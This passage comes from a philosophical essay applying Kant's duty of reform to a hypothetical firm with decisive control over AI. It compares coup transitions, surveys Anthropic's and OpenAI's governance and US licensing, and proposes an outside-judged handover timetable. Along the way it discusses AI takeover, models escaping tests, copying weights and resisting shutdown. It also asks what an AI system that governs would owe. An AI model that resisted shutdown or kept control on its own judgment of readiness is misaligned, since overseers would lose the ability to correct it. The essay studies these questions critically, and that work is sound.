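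A coup maker's promise to restore democracy is much weaker evidence of intent than it used to be. Bermeo (2016), in *Supplemental List of Coded Coups*, found that coup makers made this promise in 7 of 21 takeover statements before 1989 and in 11 of 13 afterwards. Now that nearly all of them make it, the promise no longer distinguishes rulers who intend to leave from those who have learned what foreign governments want to hear.

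More recent events are less encouraging than the figures up to 2004. Powell (2024), in *the return of military regimes*, describes data he gathered with Salah Ben Hammou showing that African armies in earlier decades typically handed power to a civilian quickly, or at least made a show of doing so. (A civilian president could still be the army's choice, so this does not contradict the low rate of elections before 1990.) The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organization, finds that the juntas of this decade have mostly promised elections by a set date and then missed it. The next test is Madagascar, whose military ruler has a 24-month timetable with a presidential election in 2027.

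Some interim rulers meet their deadlines without giving up power. Thurston notes in *Will We See the Gabon Model in the Central Sahel?* that Chad and Gabon both formally ended their transitions by electing the coup leader. Mahamat Déby won 61% of the vote in Chad in May 2024. In Gabon, General Brice Oligui Nguema had planned an election for August 2025 but held it in April and won over 90%. Guinea's coup leader was also elected president in December 2025. Judged only on meeting deadlines, Gabon would rank above Portugal.

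The Conversation's *Military coups in Africa* covers research on 12 post-coup transitions in five countries. The juntas either withdrew and stayed out of the election, as in Niger in 2010, or rigged the vote for their own candidate. Democracy followed only when the junta withdrew, and not always then. An election deadline is therefore incomplete unless it comes with a rule on whether the current rulers may run. The African Union bars coup makers from standing in the elections that end a transition, but it readmitted Gabon shortly after Oligui's victory.

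### How far the comparison goes

These cases suggest that a deadline helps when the person in power cannot move it. Italy needed the General Assembly's consent to stay in Somaliland, while Mali's rulers could rewrite their own charter. Portugal's officers could have postponed their election, but they would have faced consequences because the public was watching them closely. Intelsat's members could miss their target without consequences, and they did. Someone other than the steward should therefore decide whether to extend its timetable.

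Four cases cannot show how often this works. They come from very different periods, and someone looking for dramatic contrasts would choose them. A fair estimate would require a list of all interim rulers, including the forgotten ones who left on time, and the terms each accepted. The coup statistics do not provide this, because Goemans and Marinov recorded when elections took place but not whether anyone had promised a date.

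The cases also cannot show how much the deadlines mattered apart from the people who enforced them. Somaliland had a firm deadline and an outside body with authority over it, and either might have been enough. Rulers who plan to leave are probably more willing to accept a deadline, which would make deadlines look more effective than they are. The cases provide little evidence about whether an early handover is safe. Somalia's constitution lasted nine years and Portugal's has lasted fifty, although both countries held elections before the handover was complete.

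Applying any of this to the firm with decisive control over AI requires more caution, because the rulers in these cases depended on other people. Goïta needs soldiers who will fight, and Comsat needed antennas on foreign soil. Goemans and Marinov cite the political scientist Barbara Geddes's idea that military regimes tend to break up from within because many officers would rather return to the barracks than keep quarrelling over politics. Those pressures are much of the reason interim rulers leave.

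A firm may not need its own territory, an army or taxes. In the model, its chance of keeping power without anyone's consent could be close to 1, in which case it would give up control only if it valued the public's choice almost as highly as its own rule. It could ignore even a very good published timetable without losing anything.

For now, though, such a firm would need chips, electricity, engineers and data centres in some country's territory. A government that controls any of these has roughly the leverage that donors had over Niger in 1999. That leverage would shrink if the firm's systems learned to design their own chips or run their own power stations, so a deadline after that point is much less useful than one before it. ECOWAS had the most leverage over Mali in early 2022 and gave it up in return for a deadline two years away.

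It is also harder to tell whether a firm has given up control. Everyone in Mogadishu could see that the Italian administrator had gone. But a firm, unlike Italy, could keep a copy of what it handed over. It could openly transfer its best system to a public agency and still have the weights on a server abroad. An inspector would have to account for every copy before anyone could say that the firm had met its deadline.

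## What AI developers and governments have provided for so far

No AI developer today is an unauthorized steward in the full sense, because each one operates under a state that can give it orders. In June 2026 the US government gave such an order to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Lee (2026) reported in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that Anthropic had to pull its two most powerful models from the market on 12 June. They did not return until 1 July. The order took effect, so public authority over AI developers still functions, at least in the United States.

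A company that is still subject to a state has to obey the law, and nothing in Kant's argument obliges it to plan its own replacement as a ruler. But if a developer ever became more powerful than the state, governments would have lost much of their leverage over it, and the arrangements already in place would matter a great deal. The duty of reform suggests checking whether those arrangements state that the holder's control will end, set a date for this, allow someone outside to stop the holder, and bar the holder from gaining more control in the meantime.

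### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, it is a public benefit corporation. Directors of this type of Delaware company must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The general public cannot sue to enforce this balancing, because Delaware law reserves that right for stockholders with a large enough holding.

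Two private groups choose the company's directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Seven of the co-founders jointly own a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the trust's power would be phased in according to time and the money the company raised. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, gives 2027 as the latest year for the trust to gain a majority. By October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four seats. Anthropic has therefore shown that a developer can commit to giving up some control by a date and then do it, although it gave that control to a body it had designed.

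The majority was also less secure than it looked. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), posted three weeks before the filing, lists three sitting directors chosen by the trust, three chosen by stockholders and one empty trust seat, with the chief executive entitled to break ties. The trust could have secured its majority by filling the seat.

The founders' share does have a stated end condition. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been in their joint company for 90 days straight, so five would have to leave. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven can direct the vote. If only three were left, two could direct it.

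This condition does not depend on whether a public body is ready to take over, and the founders could easily stay for decades. After that, the trust would still elect most of the board. That power has no expiry date, and the trustees choose their own successors. The board would also split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which would slow down anyone trying to replace the directors. The plan never brings in anyone elected by the public or appointed by an elected government.

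Commentators dispute whether the trust can check the founders in the meantime. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they act mainly through the directors they pick. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Under the earlier terms, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who drafted the arrangement called this a failsafe against the trustees, and a company needs some remedy if its trustees go badly wrong. But a check that the founders can remove with their employees' help would be weak if the founders ever governed everyone else.

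Anthropic's best defence is that the alternative was control by ordinary shareholders, who might push for profit at the expense of safety. Kant gives no reason to prefer the shareholders, since owning shares, however many, gives them no more public authority than the seven founders have. The defence is weaker where Anthropic says in the filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may be, but Kant rejected the same argument when people made it for good monarchs.

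### OpenAI's promises of a wider say

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described something much closer to what Kant would ask for. He told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board, but no such board followed.

OpenAI made a different promise in the charter it published in 2018. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. Few companies name an event that would make them give way to a rival. But OpenAI would decide whether the event had occurred and whether the rival deserved help. The power would also go to another developer. OpenAI also promised to avoid uses of AI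 that "unduly concentrate power", but it would have to enforce this limit on gaining control against itself.

In 2023 OpenAI leaders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, but admitted that they did not yet know how to arrange this. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out methods, and in 2025 it surveyed more than a thousand people about the rules for its models and changed some of the rules in response. These consultations are useful because they give OpenAI information it would not otherwise hear, as Kant thought pamphlets did for a king, but OpenAI remains free to ignore the answers.

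An elected official had a part in setting the terms of OpenAI's present structure, whereas Anthropic wrote its own. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general from the company's restructuring in October 2025. The memorandum confirms that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of the business, may appoint and remove all of the company's directors. It also lets the foundation's safety committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

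The people who would use these powers are not very independent of the company. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the chief executive or a delegate still makes the first decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

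OpenAI's history also gives a reason to doubt that a legal power to stop a company will work when someone uses it. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, which it had the legal right to do. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and within four days Altman was set to return and most of the directors who had dismissed him were set to leave. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown of trust and not a dispute about safety, so the episode did not test whether a board can stop a dangerous model. But it does suggest that a board's legal authority is not enough unless employees are willing to carry out its orders.

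### Dates for hiring an auditor

The US government has set some dates, but they are for when monitoring begins. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The companies promised safety controls and independent audits, but the accord was voluntary and contained no deadlines. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, the Straits Times reports in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

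Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to take three steps by 31 December. Each would form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is also to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

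These commitments are better than nothing, and anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies have not agreed on a date for the auditors to finish, and a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. The Intelsat treaty set a similarly soft target, which its members missed by three years. The companies also choose and pay their own auditors, so even though an audit may be honest, people the company has wronged have no particular reason to believe it.

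The government's task force also has a schedule. It began work in October on a 120-day clock and told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Incident reports would help a future regulator, because officials need to know how a model escaped its test environment before they can write a rule about it.

### Licensing under an unpublished framework

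The government has used much more power outside the accord. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directed the national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and then a framework under which developers could volunteer unreleased models for assessment. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, emphasizes that section 3(c) of the order disclaims any mandatory licensing.

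The order against Anthropic came ten days later. The Brennan Center (2026) describes it as a chaotic ban on foreigners' use of the new Claude Fable 5. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an article in the law and national security publication Lawfare, concluded that the result is licensing in practice.

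Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finalized the framework in early August but declined to publish it. In Kant's terms, this outside check is despotic in form, because the same officials set the rule and decide whether a company has broken it. A developer cannot know beforehand what would keep its model off the market, and nobody else can tell whether two developers were treated the same. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary and suspects that the order against Anthropic had more to do with a long feud between the company and the administration than with the model. It also notes that Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but not in this way.

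In the second appendix to *Perpetual Peace*, Kant holds that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim could not be made public without defeating itself. Secrecy alone does not violate this principle. The government has a good reason to keep the questions on its cyberattack test secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to the test. But it could still publish its criteria, as an examining board can publish its syllabus and pass mark without publishing next year's paper. If officials were using the framework to punish a company they disliked, they could not announce that aim without defeating it, and publishing the criteria would make it much harder to achieve.

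None of this entitles a developer to ignore the government's orders. As an imperfect public authority, the government may claim Kant's permission to keep a crude form of licensing while Congress works out a better one, because dropping it immediately might leave no check at all. The permission does not cover keeping the framework secret, because publishing it would not cause the legal order to collapse.

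Congress could separate the making of the rules from their execution. In December *The strongest AI bills yet*, also from Transformer, compared three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and each would leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in how much they demand:

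| Proposal | Distinctive terms |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval required before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow; most measures start after 18 months |

Limiting the growth of AI capabilities would be almost the same as barring firms from gaining more control, since a firm that cannot build a much stronger system cannot easily become too powerful for its regulator. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go further and outlaw superintelligent systems.

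If any of the three proposals passed, developers would remain private companies that follow rules made by an elected legislature. In a country with working institutions, this is all Kant's account requires of them. People outside the United States would still have no vote on rules that affect them through American models.

### What developers ask of the models

So far the steward has been a group of people. Some proposals for an AI guardian put a machine in charge instead, and a firm might gradually do the same by leaving more and more decisions to its AI systems. What developers train those systems to do would then matter more than who sits on the board.

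In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes the character and conduct it trains the model toward. Under the constitution, Claude should give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development, above even its broader ethical judgment. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it may not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work, copy itself out of their reach, or resist retraining or shutdown. Anthropic's reasons are that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it, and that nobody can yet verify from outside that a model's judgment deserves trust.

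The reasoning is close to Kant's argument about the state of nature. A model that overrode its overseers whenever it was confident would add a very powerful party to those acting on their own judgment.

Anthropic also asks Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Coups and rigged elections have needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and could be stopped if enough of them refused. If AI systems do that work, this check disappears unless the systems refuse too. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider whether people widely recognize the process as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold the power to account, and whether the bid is made openly. A company that privately decided to block all its rivals and published its reasons the next day would do badly on all three.

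This rule bars gaining control more explicitly than anything in Anthropic's share structure does, but it binds the model, and a firm that wanted to break the rule could try to train a model without it. Anthropic writes that it has internal mechanisms to prevent its own official channels from misusing Claude, and that it wants to make them easier for outsiders to trust. Until outsiders can inspect both those mechanisms and Anthropic's training, the rule depends on the company's good faith and on the training having worked.

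The constitution also gives an unusually Kantian explanation of why Anthropic has the final say over Claude. Anthropic bases its authority on existing laws and norms that make it responsible for Claude, not on any special virtue or wisdom of its own. It adds that a model that picked a different overseer for itself would already be acting dangerously. This is a much better argument than the share filing's claim that the founders are specially equipped. It also implies, though the filing does not draw this conclusion, that if the law gave oversight of Claude to a public body, Anthropic's claim would pass to that body.

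OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets rules for its models, has similar provisions on correction. A model may not treat its own survival, avoiding shutdown, or gathering computing power and other resources as goals in themselves. It also may not appoint itself an enforcer of law or morality.

Neither company gives a date for changing any of this. Anthropic expects to give its models more independence as trust in them grows, and it urges great caution about granting AI systems power that people could not take back. Greater independence therefore depends on Anthropic's judgment of how trustworthy the model is. The model gains freedom of action as this condition is met, whereas a ruler under Kant's duty of reform should lose it as conditions become ready for reform.

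### Whether an AI system can owe anyone reform

Suppose an AI system ends up governing anyway. It settles disputes and enforces its decisions, and no official can overrule it. Does it have a duty to bring about a republic?

For Kant, only a person can have a duty, and a person is a being whose actions can be imputed to it, meaning that it can be held responsible as their free author. A thing cannot be held responsible in this way, so if a dam fails and floods a village, the villagers may blame the engineers but not the dam. Whether any AI system could be a person in this sense is unsettled. A model's fluent talk about its obligations does not settle the question, because a system trained on human writing would talk that way whether or not it was a person.

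Kant's account of right rules out the view that an AI steward owes us a republic while we owe it nothing. In the introduction to the *Doctrine of Right* (6:241), he sorts beings by whether they have rights and whether they have duties, and concludes that people stand in relations of right only to beings that have both. He says that beings with duties but no rights would be human beings without personality, such as serfs or slaves, and he leaves that class empty. If an AI steward can have the duty to build a republic, then it is a person and has some claim to be considered in the constitution it helps to build. If it has no rights because it is a thing, it has no duties either, and someone else must have them.

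Companies have legal duties, although nobody thinks a company has a free will. But a company acts through directors and employees, and a court that fines it relies on those people to change what it does. An AI system that governs without human officers has no such people to make that change.

Weinrib's argument for the duty of reform has a similar gap, because it relies on the justification rulers give for their own rule. A machine that enforces rules without claiming any right to do so has no such justification to contradict. The argument still applies to the people who built the machine or who tell the public to obey it, because they do make such a claim.

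So the duty falls first on those who build and run the system, and it would stay with them even if the system turned out to be a person too, just as a king who appoints a regent still has to answer for the appointment. Thousands of people may have worked on the system, and most of them could not change it alone. The largest share of the duty therefore belongs to whoever still can, whether that is the directors who can order retraining, the engineers who control access to the system, or the government that controls the power supply.

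The hardest case is a system that nobody can change any longer. Its builders have already failed in their duty, and the most they can do is tell everyone what they know about how it works. If the system is a thing, Kant's ban on rebellion would not protect it, because the ban protects a sovereign will and a thing has none. But if it runs the only courts, people who suddenly destroyed it could lose every legal protection they have, so they would have Kant's usual reason to build other courts first.

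### Accepting shutdown and preparing a successor

Both companies ask their models to accept shutdown, but Kant asks more of a ruler. If the king were willing to abdicate the moment anyone told him to, but had never trained a judge or opened a register of voters, his abdication would leave the duchy with no law. An AI system that ran a country's courts could do the same harm by shutting down on request.

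If the firm that controls an AI system is itself the unauthorized steward, a system that accepts every correction helps keep the firm in power. Anthropic anticipates part of this problem. If someone steals Claude, or if people inside Anthropic try to train it without authorization, Claude is supposed to withdraw its help and become passive rather than try to restore the rightful authority. Even then, it may not deceive anyone, escape or resist shutdown.

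Anthropic and OpenAI are right not to ask their systems today to work actively toward a lawful successor. A system that did so would have to decide which candidate was lawful, and perhaps persuade voters or weaken the people in its way. If its judgment were bad, it would be seizing power in an attempt to found a republic. Kant's objection to a king who picks his own replacement also applies, since a successor that the system chose alone would have no better title to rule than the system itself.

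An AI system has many options between doing nothing and choosing the next government. It could keep full records of its decisions so that a human court could reopen them. It could teach officials to do its work and warn them when they are losing the skill. It could also decline new responsibilities that would make it harder to replace, and tell both its owner and the public how dependent on it they have become. If its builders authorize these steps in advance, it can take them without favouring a particular successor or resisting anyone's orders. A developer could write them into its rules for models now, while people accountable to the law still control those models.

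## Who judges readiness, and what a defensible timetable contains

A steward could keep good records, train officials and decline new powers for decades without ever leaving, so at some point somebody has to say that a successor is ready. Every argument for delay, whether it comes from a king who has no judges or a guardian who sees danger everywhere, has the same weakness, which is that the person who gains from the delay also decides when it ends.

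### Judging in one's own case

Kant objects to war partly because states have no tribunal to plead before, so each "is the judge of his own case". The stronger side wins, whether or not it is right. A steward that decides when its own control should end is in much the same position, even without violence, because it rules on its own disagreement with the public about whether it may stay another year.

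This matters more because holding power affects people's judgment. Kant did not want even philosophers to become kings, because he believed that possessing power inevitably corrupts the free judgment of reason.

The corruption can occur without greed, because even honest directors get plenty of evidence against leaving early and almost none against staying late. If a steward leaves too early and a rival's system causes a disaster, everybody finds out, but if it stays ten years too long, nothing much happens and its staff credit the calm to their own vigilance.

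Some invented numbers illustrate how much a bias like this can prolong the steward's control. Suppose the world is ready, the steward reviews the question once a year, and its caution lets it recognize readiness only one time in five. The chance that it is still in charge after *n* reviews is 0.8ⁿ, or 33% after five years and 11% after ten. With an outside body that recognizes readiness four times in five, the chance falls below 1% after three reviews. The calculation treats the reviews as independent, which makes both judges look better than they should, since people who have talked themselves into a mistake usually repeat it. The outside body could also end the control too soon, so it needs its own engineers and should not rely on the steward's briefings.

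The outside body would itself need a judge, a regress Kant recognized. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, quotes his remark that the human being is an animal in need of a master, and that any master will be another human being who needs one too (8:23). Kant called this the most difficult problem of all, and nobody has solved it since. Still, the outside judge can improve on the steward without being especially wise, provided it gains nothing by answering "not yet". Similarly, the risk of an incompetent football referee is no reason to let the home captain award the penalties. A panel whose salaries stopped on the day of the handover would gain by delaying it, so its members should serve a fixed, paid term whatever they decide.

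### The publicity test

In the second appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (8:381), Kant argues that anyone who claims a right must be able to claim it openly, because we can conceive of justice only as publicly known. From this he derives the publicity test, which can identify unjust plans before anyone carries them out. A maxim that affects other people's rights fails the test if declaring it would defeat the agent's plan or inevitably turn everyone against it. Kant thinks such universal resistance could arise only because the maxim threatens everyone with injustice.

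Kant's publicity test is hypothetical. Novak (2025) explains in *Kant's principle of publicity, global governance, and international negotiations* that a maxim must be able to survive publication, but the agent does not always have to publish it. An official can therefore apply the test privately.

One of Kant's examples fits the steward closely. A state has promised an ally money or a province, and its safety now seems to depend on breaking the promise. Its ruler claims two roles. As sovereign, he made the promise and answers to nobody. As the state's highest official, he must answer for its safety, and in that role he releases himself from the promise. Kant replies that a ruler who announced this principle in advance would find no allies. The directors of a firm could try the same argument. As trustees they promise to leave in three years, and as the people responsible for safety they later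 find that they can't. If they had said at the outset that their responsibility for safety could always override the promise, no government would have planned around the date.

The directors might adopt the policy "we will hand over when we judge the world ready" while privately intending to find the world unready for as long as they enjoy running it. That intention clearly fails the test, because if they admitted it, officials would stop cooperating and everyone would look for another way to be rid of them.

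Sincere directors are harder to rule out with the publicity test, since they can publish their policy and probably will. Whether the policy fails the test depends on whose reaction counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that Kant's general argument refers to an ideal, rational public, while his examples depend on what real opponents could do to frustrate the plan. An ideal public would probably reject even a sincere policy, because each member would see that she has no remedy if the directors misjudge, and that the directors lose nothing by misjudging in their own favour. A real public might approve of the policy, particularly if people like the firm's products.

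By contrast, the directors lose nothing by declaring the policy "we will hand over on a published date unless an outside body extends it". The policy works only if they declare it, because ministries must know the date to hire and train people for it, and a secret date would not bind the directors.

This fits Kant's second principle, at the end of the appendix (8:386), that maxims which *need* publicity to succeed agree with both right and politics. He reasons that if a policy can succeed only once people stop distrusting it, it must conform to their rights. He postponed a fuller explanation and never gave it.

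As it stands, the second principle is too broad. A protection racket also needs publicity, because shopkeepers have to know what happens to people who don't pay. Kant's remark about distrust suggests limiting the principle to publicity that works by giving people a reason to trust the policy, as a published date does. The racketeer's announcement works by frightening people. A firm that threatened to cut off any country that prepared for its departure would likewise need publicity only to frighten.

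### When openness costs nothing

Kant himself says that a maxim isn't just merely because it can be made public, since someone with decidedly superior power has no need to hide it (8:385). In his example, a large state wants to absorb a small one that lies across its territory. If it said so, the small states would unite against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a large state could say so freely if it knew nobody would intervene, and in general, the stronger the despot, the more maxims can be made public safely. A firm with decisive control over AI could likewise publish a plan to stay in control for five hundred years.

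A blog post on Kant's international thought, *affirmative principle of publicity* (2009), concludes that no rightful condition exists where the powerful can be open about their plans without risk to themselves. The directors can ask themselves whether they would have to do anything differently if everyone objected to what they are about to announce. If not, they stand outside the law and deserve little credit for their candour.

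The post also argues that only Kant's second principle can secure justice, but this is doubtful in the firm's case. A firm that needs nobody's trust has no plans that depend on winning it, so the second principle has nothing to apply to. The firm would first have to make itself need trust by giving other people the practical means to stop it. Once they have those means, an announcement that turns everyone against the firm would defeat its plans, and the test would work on the firm as it does on everybody else. This is easier to arrange early. MacAskill wants to hold his convention on the intelligence explosion before imbalances of power between nations become irreversible, and the same reasoning applies to a firm.

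The test also depends on people speaking up. Fang argues that a ruler can foresee opposition to a law only if people have already publicly supported or opposed similar laws, and doing so takes judgment and courage. Directors who have made criticism hard to find cannot cite the lack of criticism as evidence that their policy passes.

Applied crudely, the test would condemn some just actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of police planning a surprise operation against a local mafia. If they announced the day, the mafiosi would hide, but nobody would conclude that the operation was unjust. Publishing the rule is enough, and the details can stay secret, as with the government's cyberattack test. Engineers therefore need not announce the hour at which they will move a model's weights from one building to another. But the deadline for ending the firm's control should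 not be secret, because the firm would be hiding it from the people to whom it owes the handover.

Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century English utilitarian, argued that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and that the enlightened few should keep this opinion fairly quiet too. A steward's directors who were tempted by this argument might promise a handover in three years to keep people calm, and decide later whether to honor the promise. The publicity test is most effective against this kind of plan, because the plan would fail if people learned of it.

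### Duties that cannot wait

The firm may set its own timetable only where no legislature can yet overrule it and its sudden departure would cause legal orders that depend on it to collapse. Even then, the timetable covers only some of its duties, just as Kant let rulers delay carrying out the wide laws but not the strict ones. The firm must do at once whatever it can do without long preparation or danger to anyone's legal order.

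The firm can stop acquiring control today, since refraining takes no preparation. But if it is holding off dangerous rivals, it may have to keep improving its systems to keep doing so. The freeze should therefore cover the matters the firm decides and the people it binds. When the firm wants to strengthen its defences, outside reviewers should ask whether the same improvement would let it do something new to everyone else.

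The firm can begin disclosure the same day by stating what it controls, how many copies of its weights exist, whom it has blocked and why, and what it has promised to whom. In *Making the Ideal Real*, Zinkin (2016) finds in Kant a moral duty not to keep our maxims of action secret. She contrasts this with Christine Korsgaard's view that people may sometimes sidestep the moral law in the face of evil. A steward surrounded by dangerous rivals would want to make roughly Korsgaard's argument. The duty covers the principles the firm acts on, so it does not require the firm to publish anything that would help someone build a weapon.

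American secrecy rules are a decent model for handling information that is too dangerous to publish. An agency may sometimes refuse even to confirm that a document exists, because confirming it would reveal its contents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rule allowing such refusals can pass Kant's test if people have debated the grounds for refusing and someone checks how officials use them. The firm could likewise keep the workings of its defences secret under a published rule, as long as the reviewers see everything.

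The firm can also leave its critics alone and accept review without waiting for its successor. Courts already exist, and a panel of sitting judges could hear a first complaint within weeks. If the firm says that no court understands the technology well enough, it can lend the court engineers who answer to the judges.

Finally, the firm can keep its decisions reversible. It should not sign a thirty-year exclusive contract, close an agency that a successor might want, or let its rules stay in force without renewal. This duty becomes more important once there is a deadline, because a steward that has to leave in March may spend the months before then making its decisions hard to reverse, so that its departure changes nothing.

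Founding a successor and testing whether it works take longer. People have to agree on who will make the rules, hire staff, and let the staff practise on real cases. Without these steps, the successor might formally exist but be unable, on the day it takes over, to stop a dangerous system.

### A worked example

Suppose that only the firm can hold off unsafe rival systems, that courts in many countries run on its machines, and that no legislature can yet overrule the firm. The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has evidence that three years would be better than two or four.

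| When | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The firm stops acquiring control and discloses what it holds. Courts in five countries receive keys: any two can block a new release, and any four can shut down a running system. | The firm |
| Month 1 | Nine judges begin reviewing the firm's decisions. Its rules now lapse after six months unless the judges renew them. | The highest courts of willing countries, which choose the judges by lot |
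| Month 6 | A founding conference opens. The firm gives evidence but has no vote. | Delegates of the peoples concerned |
| Month 18 | First deadline: an agreed text for the successor. | The conference |
| Months 18–36 | The successor hires staff, practises, and takes over routine decisions. | The successor, with the nine judges checking |
| Month 36 | The firm's control ends. | Nobody needs to decide anything |
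| Months 36–48 | At most two extensions of six months each. | Six of the nine judges |
| Month 48 | Control ends in any case. | Nobody |

The practice period needs a fair way of measuring readiness. The successor's officials might decide a hundred real cases without seeing the firm's answers. If they agree with the firm in 88, the judges should review the other 12 on their merits, because counting them as failures would define readiness as thinking like the firm. They might find that the firm was right in five, the successor was right in four, and three could go either way. The successor would then be about as good as the body it is replacing. Its officials would also improve as they decided cases, since governing is partly learned through practice.

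To get an extension, the firm would have to name exactly what is not ready, show what it has done about it, and say what will have changed by the new date. "The world is still dangerous" should never be enough, because it will be true every year. If the work is late because the firm neglected it, the judges may still have to extend the deadline to prevent a collapse, but they should put somebody else in charge.

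If the judges do not answer a request to stay, the request should fail. If the firm could instead stay until the judges told it to go, it would benefit whenever they could not agree or could not meet.

Even if the danger in month 47 is serious, a final limit of 48 months is less reckless than it looks, because it ends only the firm's authority. The firm's engineers can keep the machines running on someone else's orders.

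The timetable must also specify who gives those orders if the conference fails. Intelsat's members could negotiate slowly because the interim terms continued in the meantime. Suppose, in invented units, that one government values the interim terms at 10 and the likely permanent terms at 6. It will make sure the talks fail if failure keeps the interim terms in force, but it will sign if failure brings in a caretaker it values at 3. The other governments must also value the caretaker less than the permanent terms, or one of them will stall instead.

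So a good default is one that everybody can tolerate but nobody wants. Here the nine judges could name a caretaker council that could maintain existing protections and stop dangerous systems, but could not make new rules or approve new releases. This would irritate governments and companies waiting for better AI, and the conference would have to reconvene every six months until it reached agreement.

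Delegates may reasonably bargain behind closed doors. Novak notes that writers who want more transparency in world politics tend to overlook how much of it is negotiation, and that there are respectable arguments for keeping negotiations private. A delegate who gives up a point in public may lose support at home. Private bargaining is compatible with publishing the delegates' instructions, the text and the votes. It does not justify secret clauses, since Kant considered a secret article in a treaty of public law a contradiction in its content.

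The timetable also needs precise wording. Kant lists, among the tricks of dishonest politics, drafting a public agreement in terms that one can later interpret to one's own advantage. A clause under which the firm will "substantially complete its transition" would make this easy. A better clause would end control at noon on a specified date and define control to include every copy of the weights and every veto.

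### Dates, conditions and rivals who wait

A fixed date alone is easy to check, but it may fall before the successor is ready or long after. A readiness condition is closer to Kant's own limit on delay, but the steward usually controls both the evidence of readiness and the speed of preparation.

Conditions without dates do have a proper use. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that states hold back superintelligence until conditions for going ahead are met. The prohibition would have no end date, but it would bind all the parties, which makes it much easier to justify than one party's control over the rest. Whoever enforced it would still hold a good deal of power, so that office should have a fixed term.

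Setting a date that an outside body can extend shifts the burden of proof from the public to the firm. The firm has to prove that something specific is not ready, or it gets no extension. With only a condition of readiness and no date, the public would have to prove its readiness to a judge who would prefer to find it unready.

One objection is that a published date gives rivals a reason to wait. A group could hide a half-finished system for three years and plan to launch it in month 37, knowing the firm will be gone by then.

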